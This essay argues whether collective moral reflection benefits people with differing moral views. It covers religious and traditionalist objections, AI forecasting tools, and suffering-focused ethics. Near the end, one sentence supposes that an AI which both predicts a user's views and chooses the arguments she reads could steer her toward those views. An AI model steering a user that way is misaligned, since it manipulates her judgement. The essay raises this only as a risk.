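Utilitarians can expect reflection to make people more willing to permit what utilitarianism requires, and they can expect greater wealth to shift resources towards linear aims. They have less reason to expect many people to become utilitarians. People with suffering-focused views can hope for similar gains if their concern for suffering is linear. But fanaticism could give the two groups different priorities, with utilitarians pursuing tiny chances of vast happiness and the others trying to remove tiny chances of vast suffering.

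Gouiran and Cova cite a study in which open-minded thinkers were slightly less likely to favour categorical bans on disputed practices. Among rights-based views, support may therefore shift from those that allow no exceptions to those on which rights usually, but not always, outweigh benefits. Wilkinson notes that person-affecting views can also produce fanatical verdicts when combined with expected value, because the benefits to existing people could be unlimited too.

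Longer moral reasoning is most likely to weaken views that condemn harmless acts. Royzman, Landy and Goodwin (2014), in *Are good reasoners more incest-friendly?*, found that people who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test were less likely to treat harmless violations of social norms as moral wrongs. Many religious and traditional moralities include rules against such acts, about sex, food or the dead. Common-sense morality may also lose the parts that are hardest to explain, but it should keep the permission to put one's own family first, because reflective people tend to be lenient.

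Someone whose moral view loses support through reflection may reasonably call the drift a bias if people would have moved the same way whether or not her view was correct. Scientists also prefer simple theories, but they reject a simple theory that predicts an eclipse on the wrong day. In ethics, the closest equivalent to that kind of test is a firm judgement about a particular case, so people who discard every judgement that doesn't fit their theory have lost the test. If they gave up a conviction only because they couldn't state the rule behind it, she can fairly say that they have shown nothing about whether it was true.

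Someone who gives up a moral conviction during a long discussion may complain that the discussion was biased towards simple theories. Her complaint is weaker if the other participants found a specific fault in the conviction. If she learns that she would have made the same judgement at a risk of 1 in 100 as at 1 in 1,000,000, she has a reason to doubt it that has nothing to do with simplicity. An anti-realist has more freedom to keep her convictions, because she makes no mistake if she still cares more about her loyalties than about tidy principles after full reflection. Researchers could test for the bias by telling some participants in a long discussion that they may keep convictions they can't explain. If only the other participants moved towards simple theories, the rules of the discussion would have caused the change.

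## Religious, traditionalist and communitarian verdicts

The case for reflection assumes that people will accept reflection as a way to judge their moral views. Many religious believers and traditionalists accept this only up to a point.

Most traditions involve a great deal of argument. In one Talmudic story, the rabbis dispute whether an oven is ritually pure. Rabbi Eliezer stands alone against the majority, and a voice from heaven announces that he is right. Rabbi Joshua replies by quoting Deuteronomy, "It is not in heaven". The majority's ruling stands despite the voice, but none of the rabbis asks whether the law of Moses binds them.

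An Islamic legal maxim, stated in Article 14 of the Mecelle (the Ottoman civil code of the 1870s), leaves no room for independent reasoning (*ijtihad*) on a point that a clear text has settled. Cardinal John Henry Newman set a similar limit for Catholics in *An Essay in Aid of a Grammar of Assent* (1870). He thought that a believer may investigate the grounds of her faith but can't inquire whether it is true, because a person who inquires is in doubt.

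A tradition can welcome reflection on what its commitments mean while rejecting reflection on whether anyone should hold them. In practice, the line between the two shifts. For example, a theologian who asks whether the ban on usury covers savings accounts may conclude that the Church misread the ban for centuries.

### How reflection could destroy knowledge

The secular philosopher Williams (1985) gave one reason to resist the more searching kind of reflection, arguing in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* that reflection can destroy ethical knowledge. This knowledge uses "thick" concepts, which describe an act and also give people a reason to do it or avoid it. His examples include cowardice, lying, brutality and gratitude, and "sacrilege" and "honour" work in the same way. Facts can show that someone has misapplied such a concept. In an example from A. W. Moore's *Williams on ethics,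 knowledge, and reflection* (2003), an accusation of infidelity fails if the accused person broke no agreement.

Williams imagines a "hypertraditional" society whose members share these concepts and never reflect on them. To know something, a member must believe it, and the belief must be true, and not by accident. Someone who sees a die land on six knows that it did, because if it had landed on four, he would have believed it landed on four. A member who says that a pedlar lied can meet the same conditions, since he would withdraw the charge if the pedlar's story turned out to be true.

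Williams argues that an outsider who doesn't use the villagers' concepts can still grant that their judgements are true. He compares this to school slang. Suppose that only pupils may call a certain building "Weeds". A visitor can't properly say that Robertson is at Weeds, but he can agree that a pupil who said so spoke truly.

If the villagers begin to ask whether theirs is a good way to live, they may stop using "sacrilege" and rely on general words such as "right". Williams doubts that judgements in those words can be knowledge in the way the old ones were. The villagers have then lost the ability to form beliefs of the old kind, though the old beliefs haven't become false. Moore compares the loss to the passing of time, since on Wednesday nobody can go back to thinking of Tuesday as today. *More on Williams on ethical knowledge and reflection* (Moore, 2023) defends the claim that knowledge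 can be lost this way against the charge that it is incoherent.

A religious traditionalist can't simply borrow this argument. It works only if the villagers' judgements are part of their way of life and aren't meant as truths for everyone. If they are meant that way, they have implications the villagers have never examined, and Williams thinks it very unlikely that they were ever knowledge. Most believers who condemn sacrilege do mean their judgement as a truth for everyone, because they mean that sacrilege really offends God, whoever commits it.

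Williams himself didn't want to suppress reflection. He compared the attempt to a mother killing her children to get back the life they had disrupted. People who lose ethical knowledge may gain an understanding of history and human nature, and he denied that having ethical knowledge is necessarily the best state to be in. He also thought the present generation should pass on free inquiry and not try to fix its own values in future society, because only a belief that those values are objective could justify doing so. But many religious believers do think their values are objective, so his argument against value lock-in has little force for them.

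Williams also complicates the argument for keeping options open. Members of a traditional society can often take up modern life, but nobody today can live as a medieval samurai, and people who try to recreate an unreflective past must stop others from asking questions that have already been raised. Reflection may keep a society's choice of values open while permanently closing off some ways of life. He accepted that a society devoted to free inquiry rules out some ways of life, possibly including those most worth living.

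### Knowledge that nobody can state

Edmund Burke, in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), defended prejudice, by which he meant inherited opinions that people hold without having argued for them. He thought that each person has only a small stock of reason and does better to draw on what many generations have accumulated. He approved of reflection that looked for the hidden wisdom in a prejudice, and said that thinkers who looked for it seldom failed to find it. But a clever person can usually justify a custom whether or not it is wise, so their success is weak evidence of its wisdom.

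Michael Oakeshott explained why some wisdom might stay hidden. In *Rationalism in Politics* (1947) he distinguished technical knowledge, which people can write down as rules, from practical knowledge, which they acquire only by working alongside someone who has it. A cookery book contains technical knowledge, but reading it isn't enough to make someone a cook. In a later essay, *The Tower of Babel*, he argued that moral life is stable when people act mainly from habit and occasionally correct it by reflection, but unstable when they must defend every habit as the application of an ideal.

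There is good evidence that customs can contain knowledge their followers can't explain. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how Amazonian peoples scrape, grate, wash and boil bitter manioc over several days, which removes the cyanide. The cooks don't know about the cyanide, and a sceptic who skipped the tedious steps would notice nothing wrong at first, because the poisoning is slow. But a custom can keep people alive, or last for centuries as foot-binding did in China, and still be unjust. A custom may also outlast the conditions that made it useful.

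Leon Kass, an American physician and philosopher, made a similar case for disgust. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997), he argued that revulsion at human cloning can express a wisdom that people can't fully articulate by reasoning. He admitted that revulsion isn't an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them. Many white Americans felt the same revulsion at interracial marriage, and the strength of that feeling was no evidence of its wisdom. Disgust is at best a reason to look again before acting. Kass's view bears on whether more reflection is good or bad because reflective people are more tolerant of harmless violations of custom, and the acts they tolerate are often ones he thought people should keep finding repugnant.

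### No neutral ground

The Catholic philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre doubted that people from different traditions could find fair rules for arguing with each other. In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988) he held that standards of good reasoning belong to traditions, so nobody can compare traditions from outside them all. He counted liberalism as one more tradition, though liberals present their institutions as a neutral forum. Communitarian philosophers (MacIntyre refused the label) add that people don't choose some of their ties, such as a daughter's duty to her father.

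The Deliberative Poll in Dallas illustrates the worry. A man who believes that the elders of his community should decide such questions has to some extent conceded that individuals may judge them for themselves when he agrees to answer a private questionnaire, even if the briefing papers are fair.

MacIntyre thought traditions could learn from one another. Sometimes a tradition runs into problems it can't solve by its own standards, and he called this an epistemological crisis. A rival can then defeat the tradition rationally by solving those problems and explaining why it was bound to get stuck. He thought Galileo did this to late medieval physics. The losing side can recognise the defeat without adopting a neutral standard, because it has failed by its own standards.

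Someone judging such a contest must know both traditions almost as a native speaker knows a language. That takes years of living with other people's practices, so on MacIntyre's account a long reflection is better than a weekend's discussion. But his account doesn't guarantee that one tradition will win, since each might cope well with its own problems for centuries.

### When asking is already a fault

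Some believers object to the process of reflection, whatever its conclusion. The First Vatican Council declared in 1870 that Catholics who have received the faith under the Church's guidance can never have a just cause for changing it or calling it into doubt. On such a view, a programme that invites everyone to treat the existence of God as an open question does harm even if everyone ends up believing in God. The sign test can include that harm in the outcome.

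Secular people react similarly to some questions. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, asked people to judge a hospital administrator who must choose between paying for a sick child's transplant and spending the money on other hospital needs. Participants thought worse of him if he deliberated for a long time, even when he chose to save the child. When the choice was between two children who both needed the transplant, they thought better of him for deliberating longer. Tetlock calls values like the child's life sacred, meaning that people refuse to weigh them against money or other ordinary goods.

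This is evidence that many people count some kinds of thinking as wrong, but it doesn't show that they are right. The administrator's budget might have paid for several other children's operations, and someone who refuses to look at the budget won't find out whether it could have. Tetlock's later work suggests that the outrage can soften when people redescribe the money as the other lives it could save. A defender of cost-benefit analysis will call this a correction, while a defender of the sacred value may call it a trick of wording.

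### Development and translation

Newman offered believers a way to accept change without giving up authority. *An Essay on the Development of Christian Doctrine* (1845) compares doctrine to a living thing that keeps its identity as it grows, and lists signs that distinguish growth from corruption. For example, a true development keeps the original principles, follows logically from earlier teaching and protects what came before. Believers can still disagree about how to apply these signs. When the Second Vatican Council endorsed religious freedom in 1965, some Catholics saw a development and others saw a reversal of what nineteenth-century popes had taught.

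Authority can also speed up change, as it did when the Mormons gave up polygamy. A community that relies on unwritten custom has nobody who can announce that the custom has ended.

Jürgen Habermas proposed handling disputes between believers and everyone else by translating religious reasons into secular ones. In *Religion in the Public Sphere* (2006) he argued that citizens may speak in religious terms in ordinary public debate, but that parliaments and courts should act only on reasons they can state in terms accessible to all. Secular citizens should be ready to find something true in what believers say. The belief that God made human beings in his image, for instance, can become a claim about equal dignity. Habermas conceded elsewhere that something was lost when people replaced the idea of sin with that of guilt. The loss is greatest when a believer's only reason is God's authority.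 "God forbade it" has no secular equivalent, so she can give that reason in public debate, but parliaments and courts can't act on it.

### Reflection with some commitments fixed

Believers can avoid most of these objections by fixing certain commitments in advance and reflecting only within them. Forethought expects this constrained reflection to be popular. It suspects that most people today would dismiss open-ended reflection on the good as senseless, expect it to leave their views unchanged, or see the values it would lead them to as alien and unwelcome.

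Constraint can be sensible by the believer's own standards. Suppose an order of nuns runs a hospital and refuses to offer a certain treatment because they are 90 per cent confident that God forbids it. They value the possible outcomes like this:

| | God forbids the treatment | God permits it |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse it | 10 | 0 |
| Offer it | −100 | 30 |

Given the nuns' present beliefs, the expected value of refusing the treatment is 9 and that of offering it is −87, so they refuse. An inquiry that always found the truth would raise the expected value to 12, because they would offer the treatment in the one case in ten where God permits it. But if the hospital does whatever the inquiry concludes, an error rate above about 3 per cent makes holding the inquiry worse than not holding it. Philosophers' judgements shift with the order in which they read two cases, so the nuns could reasonably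 expect more error than that.

Good's theorem still applies to nuns who weigh the findings for themselves. If an inquiry with an error rate of 5 per cent reports that God permits the treatment, they should still be about 32 per cent confident that he forbids it, and with so much at stake they should go on refusing. The inquiry is then useless to them but harmless. It becomes harmful if they or their successors treat its conclusion as settled, or if the discussion changes how much they care about God's will, and a fixed commitment guards against both dangers.

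Constrained reflection keeps several of the benefits claimed for reflection in general. It can correct factual mistakes, unless the mistaken belief is one of the fixed commitments, and it can help people strike bargains. London and Mohseni's theorem about the arborist and the baker covers only people who become clearer about what they already value, so it fits constrained reflection better than open-ended reflection.

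The benefit most at risk is the discovery of a grave moral error. In 1845, Baptists in the American South broke with those in the North over whether slaveholders could serve as missionaries, and formed the Southern Baptist Convention. In 1995, the Convention apologised for its role in slavery and racism. Baptists on both sides had accepted the Bible's authority throughout, and many abolitionists argued from it. A shared scripture therefore didn't prevent correction, but the correction was slow, and it took a war to free the slaves.

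It also matters whether people fix their own commitments or other people's. A monk who binds himself to a rule limits his own reflection, but a government that trains every AI adviser never to question the state religion limits everyone's. If nobody can later undo the training, the result is value lock-in, however much the advisers reason within those limits.

### What religious bodies say about AI

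The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note from two of its departments, says that AI cannot currently replicate moral discernment. It draws on Thomas Aquinas's distinction between intellect, an inward grasp of truth, and reason, the step-by-step argument that depends on that grasp. The note treats AI as limited to computation, while a person's judgement grows out of a body, relationships and a history of moral formation. It also says believers should use reason to understand revealed truths more deeply, which is reflection within a tradition.

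Pope Leo's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026), followed in May 2026. Encyclicals are among the most authoritative Catholic teaching documents, and this one presents the Church's social doctrine as "a shared discernment". In the part headed *A valuable tool that requires vigilance*, Leo writes that AI systems have no moral conscience and do not judge good and evil. He adds that their answers seem objective but reflect the cultural assumptions of the people who designed and trained them, and that relying on them too much can weaken a person's own judgement. Catholic Culture's *Pope Leo breaks new ground with encyclical on AI* (2026) quotes his reason for keeping people in charge, which is that "Moral judgment cannot be reduced to calculation" because it involves conscience, personal responsibility and the recognition of another person.

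These claims count more against handing moral decisions to AI than against using it to help people think. A book has no conscience either, but a reader can still find an objection in it that she had missed. MacAskill makes much the same distinction from very different premises.

The pope sides with those who want to slow the pace of change. According to the OSV News report *Magnifica Humanitas*, he told Catholics that a "more moral AI" isn't enough if a few people decide what its morality is, and he called for political action to slow things down so that communities can still take part and ask questions. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, appeared with him at the launch of the encyclical. *Pope Leo warns of AI's risks to humanity in his first encyclical* (Shafiabady, 2026) reports that Olah acknowledged that companies like his need moral guidance.

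Some Catholics think the Church itself now encourages too much questioning. Daily Compass' *Magnifica humanitas, the thousand interpretations and a language barrier* complains that under Pope Francis, Church teaching came to "raise doubts, challenge certainties and fuel questions while avoiding answers". It contrasts John Paul II's description of social doctrine as a "doctrinal corpus" with Pope Leo's talk of communal discernment. Catholics therefore disagree about how much reflection the Church's authority permits, even though the Church has a single head.

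Other religions have joined the Vatican in a more limited statement, the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which the Pontifical Academy for Life launched in 2020 with Microsoft, IBM and others. Its principles are that AI should be transparent, inclusive, accountable, impartial, reliable and secure. Jewish and Muslim representatives signed it in 2023, and leaders of several Asian religions did so at Hiroshima in 2024. The signatories could agree because these principles concern how people should build and run AI systems and leave open whose scripture, if any, an AI adviser should treat as true.

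### What each tradition can welcome

The traditions differ in what can count as positive. The table gives a mainstream or classical version of each, and reformers within them would accept more as positive.

| Tradition | Reflection it can welcome | Reflection it has reason to resist |
|---|---|---|
| Burkean traditionalism | A search for the reasons behind a custom, followed by gradual repair | A demand that every custom justify itself |
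| MacIntyre's view | Long argument between people who know each other's traditions from inside | Deliberation under rules that one tradition presents as neutral |
| Catholicism | Shared discernment and the development of doctrine, with AI as an aid | Doubt about defined doctrine, or moral judgement delegated to AI |
| Classical Islamic law | Independent reasoning where no clear text decides | Reopening what a clear text has settled |
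| Rabbinic Judaism | Argument about what the law requires | Argument that sets the law aside |

All of these traditions can more easily accept better collective epistemics, at least on matters such as medicine or the honesty of officials. Delaying lock-in appeals to any tradition that expects someone else to control it. A church that expected to write the permanent constitution itself would have to decide whether it trusted its successors enough to leave the question open.

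Traditionalists who value a life in which people don't see their customs as optional can gain from reflection only if it happens outside their community. The Old Order Amish come close to this. They debate at length how new technology would affect the community, and they baptise only adults who choose to join, as most of their children do. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court let Amish parents end their children's schooling after the eighth grade. Justice William Douglas, dissenting in part, objected that nobody had asked most of the children for their views, and that a child might want to be a pianist, an astronaut or an oceanographer. More schooling was bad by the parents' standards, but a child who had received it might have judged it good.

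## When better collective reasoning adds power but not better aims

Most moral traditions can accept better forecasting and fact-checking because these tools don't change the traditions' aims. But they don't correct bad aims either, and may help people achieve them. This casts doubt on the premise that better thinking improves people's aims as well as their power to achieve them.

### Facts, means and ends

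Suppose a river may burst its banks in March. The town council can use a good forecast to learn how likely that is, and good planning to work out that sandbags will do more at the bend than at the bridge. Neither settles whether to protect the almshouses or the golf club if there aren't enough sandbags for both. If the council has always favoured the golf club, better forecasting and planning will help it protect the golf club more reliably.

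Forethought has published designs for AI tools that might soon be feasible. *Design Sketches* (2025) covers five tools for collective epistemics, and *Design sketches* (2026) adds three for "strategic awareness", including automated open-source intelligence (the analysis of publicly available information).

| Tool | What it would do | What it mainly improves |
|---|---|---|
| Community notes for everything | Add context to misleading content anywhere online | Knowledge of facts |
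| Rhetoric highlighting | Flag misleading sentences and misused citations | Knowledge of facts |
| Reliability tracking | Score public figures on their past claims and promises | Knowledge of whom to trust |
| Epistemic virtue evals | Test AI systems for bias, flattery and manipulation | Knowledge of which AI to trust |
| Provenance tracing | Follow a claim back to its evidence | Knowledge of facts |
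| Ambient superforecasting | Give probabilities for future events on request | Knowledge of facts |
| Scenario planning on tap | Simulate the results of a choice hundreds of times | Choice of means |
| Automated OSINT | Infer the motives behind a reported action | Knowledge of other people's aims |

None of these tools mainly helps people choose their aims. Rhetoric highlighting comes closest, because it could expose a hidden assumption in a moral argument. Provenance tracing would label each claim as a factual question or a personal opinion. A moral conviction would presumably count as an opinion, and citations can't settle whether someone should hold an opinion, though they can show where it came from.

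### The objection

*Disentangling "improving institutional decision-making"* (Lizka V, 2021) proposes a rough formula in which an institution's benefit is its value-alignment multiplied by its decision quality and other factors, such as its power. Value-alignment here means how well the institution's aims fit general wellbeing, but anyone could substitute the standard of their own moral view. If alignment is −2 and decision quality rises from 3 to 6, the benefit falls from −6 to −12.

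The objection is therefore that if a group's aims are bad on some view, and greater competence helps the group achieve them, the group's effects become worse on that view. This applies only to harm that comes from pursuing those aims. Greater competence might reduce accidental harm. For example, a mine owner who accidentally poisons a stream might stop if better monitoring showed him how much silver he was losing in the water.

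A tool that everyone uses raises the same problem on a larger scale. Multiplying everyone's effects makes matters worse on any view where their total is already negative, as with resources in the share-and-harm model. A general rise in competence is therefore good only on views where institutions do more good than harm. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have a related worry about making people cleverer before making them morally better.

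### A poultry company

Suppose a company raises 1,000,000 chickens a year but sells only 950,000, because it misjudges demand and throws 5 per cent away. Its costs are proportional to the number of birds it raises, it passes all savings on to customers, and each 1 per cent fall in price raises sales by 0.6 per cent. AI could help the company cut waste to 1 per cent by forecasting demand better, or cut the cost of each bird by 5 per cent by running its lorries and slaughterhouses more efficiently.

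| | Change in price | Birds sold | Birds raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| At present | none | 950,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Better demand forecasts | −4% | 973,000 | 983,000 |
| Better logistics | −5% | 978,500 | 1,030,000 |
| Both | −9% | 1,000,000 | 1,010,000 |

Someone who gives no weight to animal suffering will see every change as an improvement, since people get more chicken for less money. Someone who thinks these birds' lives contain far more suffering than pleasure will welcome the demand forecasts, which spare 17,000 birds a year even though the company cares only about its costs. But they will regret the better logistics, which add 30,000. The company has a reason to adopt both, and together they add about 10,000 birds a year.

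So pursuing a bad aim more competently can still do some good if it reduces waste. But if each 1 per cent fall in price raised sales by much more than 1 per cent, even the demand forecasts would increase the number of birds.

### Whose decisions to improve

Some people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, treat improving institutional decision-making as a cause in its own right. They disagree about whether this cause should include improving institutions' aims. The Effective Institutions Project proposed a definition that included bringing major decisions into line with effective altruism. Most of the 43 people who commented on the definition disliked that part. Some feared it would put outsiders off, and several thought the work should serve each institution's own preferences.

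Lizka V doubts that value-neutral work to improve institutions' decision-making does much good. Most institutions may well do a little good, since they exist to benefit somebody and rarely set out to harm anyone, but a few, such as those in factory farming, may do overwhelming harm. Better decision-making might also improve institutions' aims, but Lizka V sees no clear way this would happen.

Another defence of neutral work is that benign institutions will adopt the tools first. Even tools that anyone can use spread through particular networks, and well-meaning people might dominate the networks around forecasting. Lizka V is sceptical because some harmful institutions are efficient and quick to adopt technology, while many benign ones are slow.

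*Improving institutional decision making*, a post about which institutions to help, warns that better decisions can benefit an institution but harm the world. One commenter suspects that staff soon find out whether a decision was good for their organisation, but find out much later, if ever, whether it was good for everyone else. If so, even well-meaning staff will mostly learn to serve the organisation.

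Lizka V recommends helping institutions whose aims are already good, or improving aims and competence together. This is sensible, but it gives up the neutrality that made better reasoning attractive to people with different moral views. A bishop and an effective altruist would choose different institutions to help, and each might think the other's choice harmful.

Tomasik, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk from a suffering-focused view, suspects that forecasting tools are less valuable to people like him than philosophical work, which seems more likely to encourage compassion and tolerance. He also worries, reasonably, that such tools might speed up arms races. RAND, an American research organisation that does much work for the armed forces, has published a forecasting method with Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The subtitle of the paper, *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* by Agachi,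 Jørgensen and Hickman, is "A New Methodology to Enhance Decision Advantage", which suggests that the method is meant to give its users an advantage over others.

### How well AI can forecast

AI systems now forecast about as well as very good human forecasters on short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* notes that other AIs came second and fifth.

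*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten of Metaculus's professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is far from statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by 20 points.

Earlier claims that AI had caught up had weaker evidence behind them. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses, treats them as unreliable because most relied on questions that had already resolved, so the answers could have leaked into the AI's training data or search results. The newer tests use questions that are still open when the AI answers.

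Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares current AI with predictions that superforecasters made in July 2024, mostly working alone. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the Institute acknowledges the problem with the old baseline. That problem doesn't affect Wilson's comparison, which used new human forecasts. Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) lends this some support, finding that none of ForecastBench's 527 forecasters had clearly beaten the market prices they received, though the superforecasters hadn't clearly beaten them either.

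Choosing the means to a goal requires a harder kind of forecast. A mayor who is considering cutting the police budget wants to know what would happen to crime if she did. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Institute tested them about a year earlier. Even a good conditional forecast may not reveal causes. Crime might be high in cities that cut their police budgets because those cities were already running out of money. The evidence for AI's forecasting skill is therefore stronger for facts than for means, and researchers have barely tested forecasts that look many years ahead.

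Events eventually settle forecasting questions, so developers can score a system's answers and train it on the results, which Forethought considers a promising route to improvement. Developers have no comparable test for aims, because no future event will show whether eating chicken was wrong. Even developers who care equally about competence and aims should therefore expect faster progress on competence.

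### Who gains first

Forethought calls its tools for strategic awareness "double-edged swords". It expects the main users to be governments, companies and other organisations, because the tools may need a lot of the user's time and a large computing budget. If more computing keeps improving the results, the rich could use their better foresight to outmanoeuvre everyone else. Forethought still guesses that the tools would do more good than harm, especially if many people had them.

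The early market fits this expectation. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a co-founder of the forecasting company Preseen says hedge funds are usually the quickest buyers. Another company, Mantic, has worked for the British government and provides a large American company with likely scenarios for regulation in its sector. A poultry company with that service could foresee a ban on cages and start converting its barns or lobbying against the ban.

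Campaigners for the chickens might be able to afford the same forecast. The Hindustan Times reports that the developer of the bot that won the Metaculus Cup spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it. It also reports that FutureSearch can produce a forecast in ten minutes for a few dollars, while superforecasters can take a week and charge over $10,000. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publicly presents forecasts by three AI companies beside those of human experts. But even if everyone has equal access to forecasts and nobody misuses control of the tools, a company with more money can do more about what it learns.

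### Whether better facts improve aims

Many people's aims depend partly on factual beliefs, so better information might improve their aims. Suppose a cook boils lobsters alive because she believes they feel nothing. If she learns that they may feel pain, she might start stunning them first, even if nobody argues with her about ethics.

This works only if the false belief was her reason. If she believed it because she enjoys lobster, she may respond to the correction by deciding that a lobster's pain doesn't matter. Corrections can also remove a useful restraint. A landowner who leaves a wood standing because he thinks it is haunted may cut it down once he learns that it isn't. Forethought's community notes would appear only if a large consensus of readers found them helpful, so they are least likely to correct an error that one side of a moral dispute wants to keep.

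Better information can also reveal victims. If a clothing supplier locks its workers in at night, a journalist might discover this using cheap tools for analysing public records, and customers who already object to such treatment might shop elsewhere. But this works only if people care about the victims. Many people have watched footage from inside chicken sheds and still buy chicken. The same tools might also help a government find dissidents whom a family is hiding. Forethought concedes that information is often most hidden where analysis would be most valuable, and that cheap analysis gives people more reason to be selective about what they reveal.

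Exposing lies can improve conduct without changing anyone's values, because institutions often claim better aims than they pursue. A hospital that promises to serve the poor and then sues them over unpaid bills would score badly on a reliability tracker that compared promises with actions. Forethought hopes that such tools would lead to a "high-honesty equilibrium", in which people rarely lie because others are likely to find out. The tracker would not improve the conduct of a company that promises cheap chicken and delivers it, because that company already keeps its promise.

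Better forecasts could also prevent wars that neither side wants. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when they could settle and avoid the costs. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. If both think the northern country has a 60 per cent chance of winning, war is worth 50 to the north and 30 to the south, so both prefer any settlement that gives the north between 50 and 70. But if the north puts its own chance at 80 per cent and the south puts its own at 60, the north will demand at least 70 and the south at least 50. Those demands total more than the territory is worth, so no settlement satisfies both. A forecast that both trusted would make a deal possible.

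A forecast can also cause a war. If the north learns that the south will be much stronger in ten years, it may attack now, because the south can't credibly promise not to use that strength later. If only one side has the better forecast, that side may use it to choose a better moment to attack.

Tomasik thinks war is bad for many value systems because it harms each side and pressures both to act short-sightedly, though he isn't sure how much of the damage is permanent. Preventing unwanted wars is probably the best reason for people with different moral views to support better forecasting. But it doesn't show that better collective reasoning improves aims, since two tyrants can avoid a war with each other without becoming less tyrannical.

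### Tools for choosing ends

The accuracy of forecasts may soon matter less than how people use them. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, suggests that the real challenge may be working out how to use forecasts. Lizka V recommends that tools anyone can use be "asymmetric weapons", which are easier to use for the common good than against it. A forecast is not asymmetric in this sense, because it helps whoever has it.

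A tool that looks for conflicts between a person's moral judgements is more plausibly asymmetric, because it mainly helps people who want to check their aims. Forethought's series includes a similar idea called "reflection scaffolding", in which an AI acts as a Socratic coach. But a person whose aims are consistent and cruel would learn little from such a tool, and a traditionalist may not want to resolve every conflict it finds.

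Developers can build forecasting tools without building tools for moral reflection, and several companies already do. It is much harder to build tools for moral reflection that can't also be used for other purposes. An AI that can find the flaw in an argument about boiling lobsters can probably find the flaw in a seafood company's marketing plan, and both tasks require detailed knowledge of lobsters.

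Developers can still decide what a product draws to its users' attention. A scenario planner for poultry companies could show each plan's profit alongside how many birds it would require and how they would live. The company could turn this information off, but someone would have to decide to do so.

Forecasting might also give moral reflection some of the feedback it lacks. Before the cook reads the ten best arguments about lobsters, an AI could predict what she will think afterwards, and she could then read them and see whether it was right. Once the AI had a good record, she could consult it on questions she had no time to study. But if the AI also chose the arguments, it could steer her toward the views it had predicted, so someone else would need to choose the arguments.

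## Whether a reflective civilization would reduce suffering

A tool that improved people's aims could still be bad on a suffering-focused view if it also helped humanity survive and settle space. Someone who holds such a view may agree that people would become wiser and still expect the result to contain more suffering. This makes suffering-focused views the hardest secular test of the claim that everyone should welcome reflection.

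Someone with a suffering-focused view can still value happiness. Gloor (2016), in *The case for suffering-focused ethics*, describes most such views as pluralistic, meaning that they value other things besides reducing suffering. They differ from utilitarianism mainly on what can make up for suffering. Suppose a future contains a trillion people, of whom 999 in every 1,000 have wonderful lives and the remaining billion live in agony. A utilitarian who weighs happiness and suffering equally will think this future is very good, but someone who thinks that no amount of joy can make up for another person's agony may prefer an empty universe.

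One argument for the stricter view starts from what the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius called the Very Repugnant Conclusion. On the total view, a world in which everyone flourishes is worse than one with a vast population in pure misery, provided the second also contains enough people whose lives are barely worth living. Counting suffering ten times as heavily doesn't help, because ten times as many barely good lives would still outweigh it. A view on which nothing outweighs extreme suffering avoids this conclusion, but it has the strange implication that a dull world is better than a near-utopia with a one-in-a-trillion chance that a single person will suffer terribly.

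Settling space would multiply whatever a civilization contains, and even on less strict views the total value would not obviously be positive. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz modelled a future in which humanity as it is now spreads to other planets with its farmed and wild animals. The total is positive if each creature counts in proportion to its number of neurons, but negative if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. An animal with a ten-thousandth of a person's neurons counts for a ten-thousandth of a person under the first rule and a hundredth under the second, so the second gives far more weight to small wild animals, most of which die young and painfully. Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that changing other assumptions could make the total positive or negative again.

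### Survival and kindness

Reflection could affect the amount of suffering in two ways. The first, the kindness effect, is that it could make a surviving civilization kinder, for example to animals or to digital minds (conscious software, if such a thing is possible). The second, the survival effect, is that it could make survival and expansion more likely, because people who reason well together may avoid the wars and accidents that would otherwise destroy them.

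Let p be the chance that humanity survives and settles space without extra reflection, and D the suffering it causes if it does. With extra reflection, these become p′ and D′. If we ignore for now any suffering that would occur without humanity, reflection has a positive sign on a purely suffering-focused view when:

p(D − D′) > (p′ − p)D′

The left side is the suffering that kinder values prevent in futures that would have existed anyway. The right side is the suffering in futures that exist only because people reflected. The numbers in this table are invented.

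| Case | Chance of expansion | Suffering if humanity expands | Expected suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much kinder | 50% → 60% | 100 → 80 | 50 → 48 |
| Slightly kinder | 50% → 60% | 100 → 90 | 50 → 54 |
| Expansion was unlikely | 10% → 20% | 100 → 80 | 10 → 16 |
| Expansion was likely | 90% → 100% | 100 → 80 | 90 → 80 |

In the first case, kinder values prevent 10 units of suffering and greater survival adds 8, so reflection reduces suffering by 2 units. In the second, kinder values prevent 5 units and greater survival adds 9, so reflection increases suffering by 4 units.

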